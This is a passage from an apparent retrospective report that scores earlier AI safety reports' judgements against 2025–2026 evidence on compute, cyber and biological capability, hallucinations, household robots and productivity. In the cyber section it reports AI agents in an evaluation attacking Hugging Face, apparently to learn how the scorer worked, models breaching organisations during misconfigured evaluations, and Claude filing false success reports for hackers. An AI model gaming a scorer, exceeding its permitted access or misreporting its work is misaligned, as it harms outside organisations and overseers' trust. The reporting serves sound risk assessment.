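A training method is three times as efficient as another if it reaches the same performance with a third of the compute. In language modelling, the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. In image classification, it had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. The interim report's range of 1.5 to 3 covers both rates.

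Most later estimates are higher. The 2026 edition gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues that found a gain of about 6-fold a year for modern models. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. Compounded over three years, a 3-fold annual rate gives a 27-fold gain, a 6-fold rate gives 216-fold and a 60-fold rate gives 216,000-fold.

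The estimates differ partly because the studies measure performance differently. The 2.8-fold figure comes from language modelling over more than a decade, while the 6-fold figure comes from a range of benchmarks and more recent models. Benchmark scores also reflect enhancements made after pre-training. A review of 16 such enhancements, cited in the January 2025 edition, found that they generally used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training and improved models about as much as five times as much pre-training compute would. An estimate that includes these gains will be higher than one that covers pre-training alone.

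Distillation can raise an estimate further. A distilled model needs little compute of its own because it learns from a larger model that has already been trained. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to catch up with the leading models more than the compute needed to overtake them. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, a developer could after three years match GPT-4 with about 10²⁰ operations, which a single high-end AI chip could perform in a few days. That is very hard to believe of a model trained from scratch.

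Some improvements also save a larger share of compute at large scale than at small scale, so there may be no single rate of efficiency improvement. The compute figures for many closed models are inferred from benchmark scores, on the assumption that the models are about as efficient as others of their generation. Using those figures to measure efficiency would therefore be partly circular.

A rate of 3-fold to 6-fold a year seems most plausible for leading models, which would make the interim report's upper limit of 20 too low. The error matters for policy because governments that regulate models above a certain amount of training compute would have to keep lowering the threshold as methods improved. *The Closing Window* argues that such rules would eventually become unworkable.

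The two halves of the forecast also have to be considered together, because better methods have much the same effect as more chips. Multiplying them gives a combined gain of between 120-fold (40 × 3) and 2,000-fold (100 × 20). With the forum estimate for 2026, the plausible range is from about 700-fold (26 × 27) to 13,000-fold (62 × 216). Bengio may therefore have overestimated how much the largest runs would grow but been right, or too cautious, about the combined gain. These figures are rough, because multiplying assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale.

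### Electricity for AI in 2026

The interim report also cited a projection that AI computation worldwide would need at least 70 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, roughly as much as Austria or Finland uses. The January 2025 edition kept the comparison with the two countries but dropped the number.

Seventy terawatt-hours a year is a constant draw of 8 gigawatts. Bengio allowed 1,400 watts, including cooling, for each H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, so the projected electricity would run about 5.7 million H100s day and night.

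Very little of this electricity would go to the largest training runs. Bengio estimated that the largest run of 2023 used around 40 GWh and that this figure was tripling each year, which gives about 1.1 TWh in 2026, or less than 2% of the total. Smaller runs, research and inference would have to account for the rest. The electricity projection could therefore prove correct even if the forecast for the largest models failed.

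It is too early to score the projection that AI will use at least 70 TWh of electricity, because the year is not over. AI's use is also hard to measure, because a data centre's electricity meter does not separate AI from web hosting or storage. AI's share has to be estimated from the number of chips, the power each one draws and how much of the time it is busy, and modest errors in these can combine into a large one. Only a total below 70 TWh would refute the projection.

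### Verdicts on training compute

| Judgement | Made in | Verdict | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for leading models grows about fourfold a year | Interim report, January 2025 edition | Standing up to mid-2025, undecidable since | December 2026 |
| The largest runs will use 40 to 100 times the compute of 2023's largest by the end of 2026 | Interim report | Undecidable | December 2026 |
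| They will use roughly 100 times as much | January 2025 edition | Undecidable, but probably too high | December 2026 |
| Training methods will be 3 to 20 times as efficient | Interim report | Standing as a minimum, probably too low as a limit | December 2026 |
| Training methods will be about 27 times as efficient | January 2025 edition | Undecidable, but plausible as a minimum | December 2026 |
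| AI will need at least 70 TWh of electricity in 2026 | Interim report | Undecidable | December 2026 |

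## Cyber attacks and biological weapons: where evidence was said to be lacking

On cyber attacks and biological weapons, the reports often described the state of the evidence instead of saying directly what AI could do. The interim report said there was "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks in a way that could tip the balance towards attackers. It also said the few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI was better than the internet at helping malicious actors obtain dangerous pathogens. Readers who take such statements as reassurance can be misled even when the statements are accurate.

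### What a lack of evidence implies

The statement "there is no evidence that AI helps attackers" is true if careful studies have found nothing, but also if nobody has done any studies. It therefore describes the state of the research, whereas "there is evidence that AI does not help attackers" is a claim about AI.

How much a negative result should reassure us depends on how likely the study was to find an effect. Suppose s is the chance that a study detects help from AI if AI really does help, and f is the chance that it reports help when there is none. If the study finds nothing, then

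new odds that AI helps = old odds × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the models give real help, then reads a negative study with f = 5%. If the study had an 80% chance of detecting real help, the reader's estimate should fall to about 17%. If it had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall to about 46%, close to the 50% it would be with no study at all. A negative result also applies only to the models tested, and their successors may be much better.

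The interim report had little evidence for its judgement on biology. Bengio acknowledged that few researchers had measured whether AI helps more than existing resources, that their results were mixed, and that none had tested practical laboratory work. Yet the chapter's summary also includes the stronger claim that AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat". The studies could not support that conclusion about the threat itself.

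The evidence on cyber attacks was better. Researchers had shown that AI could hack a very insecure website, but "despite consistent research efforts" they had not got it to complete tasks with many steps that required planning. These repeated failures were evidence that AI could not do such tasks, although better tools or prompts might have drawn out more capability. The interim report's view of what AI could do in May 2024 was therefore well supported, but any expectation about 2026 had much weaker support.

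### The revised judgement on cyber attacks

The January 2025 edition had more evidence to report. Bengio described the risk as growing but "currently limited", and said that AI could do cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity. In one challenge based on real open-source software, o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, which was released four months earlier. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for security flaws, had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the discovery led to a fix.

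On one benchmark, models working without guidance still failed every challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. Bengio wrote that AI could not beat human experts and struggled with complex scenarios. He added that no published system had yet broken into a real network autonomously, and that AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders was unclear.

Progress was fast over the following year. Scores on OpenAI's hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could handle unassisted, measured by the time a human expert needs, was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, new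 models were exceeding the Institute's earlier trend. Progress on METR's software tasks had also sped up.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Short challenges are weak evidence of whether a model can carry out an entire attack, because one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. The Institute therefore built *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which an AI agent must get from a starting point to a goal without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete.

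Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. The AI Security Institute reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The three successful attempts account for 96 steps, so Mythos Preview must have averaged about 18 in the other seven, which is more than half of the steps.

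A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The same Mythos version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The interim report's judgement that models appeared unable to carry out multi-step cyber tasks was out of date by then. But The Last Ones had a planted route to the goal and few defences, so its results did not show how AI would do against a well-protected network.

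### The Institute's hardest test

The early December reports that OpenAI's models had passed the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber test come from a post and a technical report that the Institute published on 1 December. The post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), describes a cyber range with stronger security controls and no planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Institute spent five months building the range with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

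| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. This does not prove perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do as well about one time in twenty, but it is still a large change from Sol's failures. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the Institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

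The evaluators also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which they had not seen models do in earlier ranges. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that they call the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That may be right about the models' problem-solving, but the test was easier than the evaluators intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a configuration error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start, though no login credentials. The runs are therefore much stronger evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they could get in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting positions separately.

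There was also no human security team trying to stop the attack, and the Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

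Tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, show the limits more clearly because they use real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 14% to 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

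### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state and estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude's output also included false reports of success, so the hackers had to check its results.

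Those percentages come from Anthropic alone, and it published too little for outsiders to verify them. The campaign is still good evidence that attackers were using AI for much more than the translation, research and scripting that Bengio had described in the January 2025 edition. It is weaker evidence that the AI acted autonomously, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These incidents show that AI agents' ability to carry out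 cyber attacks was not limited to simulations.

Recent attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department also involved AI, according to The Jakarta Post. The attack in Britain put some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services out of action for days, Engadget reports. AI's involvement could range from help with an e-mail to control of the whole operation, so these cases show little about how much it contributed.

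It is also unclear whether AI has given attackers an overall advantage. Bengio expected this only if AI automated attacks but not the defences against them, or if attackers had access to better AI than some defenders. Hospitals and small companies may well have worse AI than their attackers, because they often run old systems and have little money for security. But defenders also use AI to find and fix flaws, and a count of AI-assisted attacks would not show how many attacks AI had prevented.

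### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, "High" means roughly that a model could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. "Critical" means that, without human help, a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems.

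OpenAI warned in December 2025 that coming models might reach its High capability rating. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold, so this rating adds little to the evidence about capability. In September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. That rating has outside support, because the Institute says its Zero Energy results for both Astra models are consistent with it.

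A model's rating describes its capabilities, but the danger to the public also depends on whether it will help an attacker. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try many times.

### Biological plans and laboratory work

The January 2025 edition expressed more concern about biological weapons than the interim report. Bengio wrote that growing evidence showed AI "lowering some barriers" to chemical and biological weapons for both novices and experts, although its practical usefulness to novices was uncertain. The main new evidence came from OpenAI's testing of o1. Evaluators preferred the model's plans to PhD experts' plans 72% of the time, and OpenAI raised its assessment of the biological risk from "low" to "medium".

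Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and manual skill as well as a good plan, and much of that skill comes from practice. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, and Bengio noted that nobody had yet published a test of how well novices did laboratory work with an AI model's instructions. The edition was therefore right to distinguish between AI models giving better advice in writing and people being more able to act on it.

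A randomised trial filled part of this gap in February 2026. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represented a procedure used in virology. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completion of the core tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed them, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

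With groups of about equal size, these percentages correspond to four successes and five. A difference of one person is no evidence that AI hindered participants, and only weak evidence that it did not help them. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate to about a fifth to nearly tripling it. The AI group would have needed roughly 13 or 14 successes for the difference to be statistically significant.

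The other results slightly favoured AI. AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 probably did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit, or a large increase in the very small number who complete all the tasks.

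### Why developers took precautions anyway

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3, which requires stronger protections against misuse for biological and other weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model needed these protections, though it had not established that it did. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, also without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Both models are from the same generation as those in the trial.

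The trial's researchers were looking for evidence that AI helped novices in the laboratory, while the developers were deciding whether it was safe to assume that it didn't. In Anthropic's tests, people who used Claude Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who used only the internet, but someone might write a much better plan with AI and still fail in the laboratory.

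Precaution can also make sense when harm is unlikely. Safeguards are worth their cost if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that they prevent a catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause and C is the cost of the safeguards. If the loss is 10,000 times the cost, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever p is above 0.01%. A trial with 153 participants cannot come close to showing that the probability is lower than that.

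The weakness of this argument is that it can justify precautions against almost any imaginable disaster if the loss is large enough. Developers therefore need some evidence that the danger is more than imaginary. The planning results provide it, although they don't show that a novice could complete a weapon. A government considering much more expensive measures, such as banning a whole class of models, would have good reason to ask for stronger evidence.

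The trial did not study people who already have resources and training, and later models may help them too. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders have little public evidence to check Anthropic's assessment of its own model.

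### Verdicts on cyber attacks and biology

| Judgement | Made in | Verdict | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models appear unable to carry out multi-step cyber tasks that need planning | Interim report | Overtaken | April 2026 |
| No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks | Interim report | Overtaken | July 2026 |
| No substantial evidence that such automation could favour attackers overall | Interim report | Undecidable | December 2026 |
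| AI struggles with more complex attacks | January 2025 edition | Overtaken for simulated company networks, standing for the hardest tests on real systems | April 2026 for networks |
| No published system has broken into a real network autonomously | January 2025 edition | Overtaken | July 2026 |
| AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders is unclear | January 2025 edition | Standing | December 2026 |
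| No clear evidence that AI helps malicious actors obtain pathogens better than the internet does | Interim report | Overtaken for written plans, standing for laboratory work by novices | May 2025 for plans |
| AI lowers some barriers to biological weapons | January 2025 edition | Standing for planning, undecidable for laboratory work | December 2026 |
| AI's practical usefulness to novices in biology is uncertain | January 2025 edition | Standing | December 2026 |

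The July 2026 date for sophisticated cyber tasks is cautious. November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, is a possible earlier date, but people made the important decisions in that campaign, and the attack on Hugging Face is clearer evidence of automation.

### What would settle the biological question

A larger trial with current models would help most. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, more than four times as many participants as in the 2026 trial. They could also use harmless tasks that more people can complete, since a test that nearly everyone fails reveals little. Participants would need enough time to learn to use the AI well, and separate groups with laboratory training would show whether AI helps people who already have some skill.

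A clear improvement on such tasks would overturn the interim report's judgement for laboratory work. If AI made little difference in several trials of this size, that would be evidence, which the 2024 studies could not provide, that it gave novices little practical help. The finding would cover only the models and people in those trials, so researchers would have to repeat the work as models improved, preferably fast enough to publish before the tested models were out of date.

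## False statements, household robots and practical usefulness

Three of the reports' judgements have lasted better than most. The interim report listed "reliably avoiding false statements" and useful household robotics among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. The third item on that list, novel ideas, did not last. The report also warned of a "significant disparity" between AI's benchmark results and its ability to apply knowledge in practice. The January 2025 edition repeated the first two judgements almost unchanged, with "consistently" in place of "reliably", and said experts were still debating how much benchmark scores reveal about usefulness.

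### False statements

A *hallucination* is false or misleading content that an AI system presents as fact, such as a reference to a book that nobody wrote. The January 2025 edition gives examples that include invented precedents in legal briefs and an invented discount fare for bereaved passengers. It adds that no known method of preventing hallucinations is fail-proof.

How often leading models hallucinate depends heavily on what people ask them. According to Aigazine, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on requests like those ChatGPT receives and had another AI model with web access check the answers. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted invented names of software packages (ready-made components that programmers install) in about 40,000 responses from each of five models. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on questions containing a false assumption and on factual questions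 in several languages, and *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the results. The hardest test is AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Artificial Analysis lists the current scores in *All evaluations*.

| Test | Model | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ChatGPT requests | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 5.8% of responses had a major error |
| Package names in code | Five models | 3.6% to 5.0% of the names were invented |
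| Questions with a false assumption | Claude Mythos Preview | Failed to reject the assumption 20% of the time |
| Factual questions in several languages | Claude Mythos Preview | 12.1% wrong, 55.2% "unsure" |
| Expert questions (AA-Omniscience) | Claude Fable 5.1 | About 24% wrong |

The last figure is calculated from two published ones. AA-Omniscience gives one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining to answer. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly but had a net score of 43, so it must have got about 24% wrong and declined about 9%.

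These numbers also give its "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis (2025) defines as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals. For Fable 5.1 that is 24 out of 33, or roughly 73%. This means that when the model does not know the answer, it usually guesses. The share of all its answers that are false is lower, at about 26% (24 out of 91).

A model can get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer. The lowest on the list, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that declined 99% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The net score is a better measure because it rewards knowledge as well as caution. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it an average of

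p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points, so it should answer only when p is above one half. Many other benchmarks do not penalise wrong answers. On those, a guess can only help, and a developer who trains a model to do well on them may be teaching it to guess.

The evidence that models hallucinate less often than they did is good but not uniform. In November 2025, only four of 40 models had a positive net score on AA-Omniscience, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44. In OpenAI's own tests, 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims and 9.6% of GPT-5's were incorrect, as Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reported. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, the share was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These two sets of figures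 come from different variants of the models, so the drop from 9.6% to 1.1% does not measure progress.

Invented software package names have hardly become rarer since 2024. The best of the five models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented 3.63% of the packages it mentioned, while the best model in a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues invented 3.59%. Several of the five are small, cheap models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest share of responses with an invented package, 2.15%, but only because it refused almost a third of the requests. Among the requests it accepted, the share was about 3.1%. An attacker can exploit these errors by publishing malicious code under a name that models tend to invent, then waiting for someone to install it.

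Making fewer errors is not the same as being reliable, especially in long documents. If each claim has a probability e of being false and the errors are independent, a document with n claims is free of errors with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

At GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate of 0.8%, a report with 100 claims would have a 45% chance of containing no errors if errors were independent. Raising that chance to 99% would require an error rate of about 0.01%, which is 80 times lower. Errors tend to cluster in difficult passages, so the chance of an error-free report is probably somewhat better than 45%, but a careful reader would still have to check all of it.

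A model that reliably flagged its likely errors would save much of that checking. Mythos Preview's frequent "unsure" answers are progress of this kind, but about 27% of its definite answers were still wrong, assuming that every answer not counted as wrong or "unsure" was correct. That is close to Fable 5.1's 26% on a different test. Both tests use hard questions, and a model that can search the web should do better in ordinary use. The fairest single figure for most people is therefore the 5.8% of everyday responses that contained a major error. That rate is still too high to rely on unchecked answers when a mistake would have serious consequences.

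### Household robots

The interim report said that general-purpose AI could plan a robot's actions but could not yet control its movements effectively. Robot vacuum cleaners were already common, but they are built for one job. A general household robot has to handle thousands of different objects in rooms it has never seen.

The main obstacle was a lack of training data. Language models learn from text already on the internet, but no comparable store of motor commands exists, and collecting them generally means running physical robots for a long time. The January 2025 edition described three ways around this. Developers could train a model on a large set of ordinary videos and then on a smaller set labelled with robot commands. They could use an existing AI model to turn videos of people into action plans for robots. Or they could train on video alone and let the model infer the actions.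 The edition predicted that such methods would "soon open up the data bottleneck".

This was at least partly right. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Only 2.4% of the examples in its first stage of training came from mobile robots doing household tasks. The rest came from other kinds of robot and from sources such as captioned images. A robot running π0.5 could carry out an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in a home that was not in its training data, but it had trouble with unusually shaped objects and unexpected events.

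The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, an outside competition organised by Stanford researchers, gives a better idea of how far this ability goes. It set 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winners adapted π0.5 and scored 26%, as they report in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025). Because the scoring gives partial credit, they completed at most 26% of the tasks in full. A simulator may get friction and soft materials wrong, which can make a task harder than it would be in a real kitchen, but it also makes tasks easier by leaving out children, pets and breakable glasses.

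Companies have begun to sell robots for the home anyway. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X started taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it for *I Tried the First Humanoid Home Robot. It Got Weird* (2025), a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. Even so, it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X planned to let owners book a remote operator for chores the robot could not do alone.

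Work that a robot does under a remote operator's control is almost no evidence of what AI can do, because a person sees the scene and decides what to do. It does show that the robot's arms and hands are good enough for some chores, which suggests that the software is the bigger obstacle. Remote operation may also help improve the software, since each session gives the company recordings to train on. Anyone judging a home robot therefore needs to know how often it finishes a chore in an unfamiliar home without a person taking over. Viewers can't learn this from a company's video of a successful attempt, because they don't see the failures.

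In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report still listed household work among the things AI could not do. There are too few independent measurements of robots' success rates in ordinary homes to show whether that changed later in the year. Given the simulated tasks and the dependence on operators, robots are unlikely to have started doing useful housework unaided within months, but AI capabilities in other fields covered by these reports have improved that fast.

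### Test scores and useful work

Lawyers' experience with GPT-4 was an early warning that test scores can overstate practical usefulness. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, and some lawyers began to use it in their work. Its score ranked much lower among people who had passed on their first attempt. Lawyers who relied on it without checking its output enough faced professional consequences for its errors.

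This is a clear example of the evaluation gap, because a bar exam supplies the facts of each case, whereas a practising lawyer has to find out which facts matter and whether a precedent exists. Bengio's interim report adds that a benchmark can be a poor measure even of what it directly tests, for example if it has too few questions or wrong answers in its key.

The best evidence on how AI affects real work comes from programming. The January 2025 edition cited studies in which GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, raised productivity by between 8% and 56%, with larger gains for inexperienced developers. METR then ran a randomised trial with experienced developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects they knew well, and for each task METR decided at random whether the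 developer could use AI.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent a lot of time reading code they then rejected. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 2% to 39% longer, and it applies to experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. The error in the developers' estimates may be the more lasting finding, because it casts doubt on surveys that ask people whether AI makes them more productive.

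METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both results were compatible with no effect. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some did not submit the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR therefore thought the true saving was probably larger. The slowdown of early 2025 is no longer a good guide to current tools, but the second trial does not establish how large the gain has become.

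Studies of output show bigger effects. He et al. found that 802 developers submitted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base, at 2.09 times the baseline rate. The developers did not necessarily produce twice as much useful software, since a pull request can be a new feature or a corrected spelling mistake.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

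### Slow adoption or weak capability

People who expect much larger benefits argue that the gap reflects slow adoption rather than weak AI. Companies need time to change how they work, train their staff and decide which tasks to give to AI, so the effects of a capable model may take years to appear.

The simplest form of that argument does not fit software development. By mid-2024, 63% of professional developers in a large survey that Bengio cites already used AI in their work, and the developers in METR's first trial had access to AI and still lost time. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding rose far more than releases, so developers were clearly using the tools.

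A subtler version of the argument fits their result well. Before a team can release software, people have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and agree that it is ready. If coding takes up a share c of that work and AI makes it s times as fast, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c/s)

A 180% increase in coding corresponds to s = 2.8. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work, which is plausible. This is only an illustration, because the formula treats more coding activity as faster coding, but it shows that very good coding tools are compatible with a modest rise in releases. Releases would rise further if AI could also do the reviewing and testing, or if companies reorganised those steps, so slow organisations and limited AI can both contribute to the gap.

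Profits are weaker evidence. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. If adoption were the only obstacle, that share should eventually rise. But one year may be too short, and competition can force companies to pass the savings on to customers. The share also wouldn't change if companies that already reported a small effect began reporting a much larger one.

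Neither explanation is enough alone, because errors that people have to catch are both a limit on capability and a good reason for companies to adopt AI slowly.

### Verdicts on reliability, robots and usefulness

| Judgement | Made in | Verdict | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot reliably avoid false statements | Interim report, January 2025 edition | Standing | December 2026 |
| No method of preventing hallucinations is fail-proof | January 2025 edition | Standing | December 2026 |
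| AI cannot do useful household work with robots | Interim report, January 2025 edition | Standing in early 2026, undecidable since | February 2026 |
| New training methods will soon open up the data bottleneck in robotics | January 2025 edition | Undecidable, with some evidence in favour | December 2026 |
| Benchmark results differ considerably from practical performance | Interim report | Standing | December 2026 |
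| AI assistance makes software developers more productive | January 2025 edition | Standing for the amount of code, undecidable for its value | December 2026 |

Two of these judgements lasted partly because they were vague. The reports gave no error rate that would count as reliable. If the standard were nine in ten everyday answers free of major errors, GPT-5.2 Thinking would already have met it. The warning about benchmarks did not specify the size of the gap between scores and useful work, so any noticeable gap would have confirmed it. The judgement on household robots was easier to disprove, because a single machine that did the housework unaided in ordinary homes would have been enough.

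## How other forecasters did over the same period

Nearly all the judgements that later results superseded had underestimated AI's abilities. That counts against the reports only if others did better with the same evidence. Several groups made numerical forecasts of the same kinds of progress, and enough of these can now be checked to allow a comparison.

### Test scores, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. One benchmark was MATH, which his group had recently released. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

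The record-breaking result came out on the day the forecast fell due. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, slightly below the forecast. The forecasters underestimated progress even allowing for this timing, because they did not expect a score above 50% until 2025, and by then o1 had reached 94.8%.

Hypermind was partly to blame because it limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of beating 50.3% by 2026.

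The Hypermind forecasters also underestimated progress on recognising actions in videos and on MMLU, where they predicted 57% and the best model scored 68%. On the fourth benchmark, which tests image classifiers on pictures altered to fool them, AI did somewhat worse than they predicted. The reports' judgement that AI cannot reliably avoid false statements has also held up, so people may be less prone to underestimate progress in reliability than in ability.

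Some forecasters learned quickly from the surprise. Steinhardt published his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022. A year later, both results fell near the middle of his range, as he reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Two benchmarks are too few to rank these forecasters with confidence, but they show that a good forecast was possible.

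The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, a tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on many kinds of questions. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. QuALITY, in the third row, tests reading comprehension on long texts.

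| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though the two groups were about equally accurate across the tournament's 38 resolved questions. The experts may have done better partly because they knew more about the current state of AI. In the first round, the superforecasters thought there was only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Many of them had apparently missed the news that the best score had just reached 50%.

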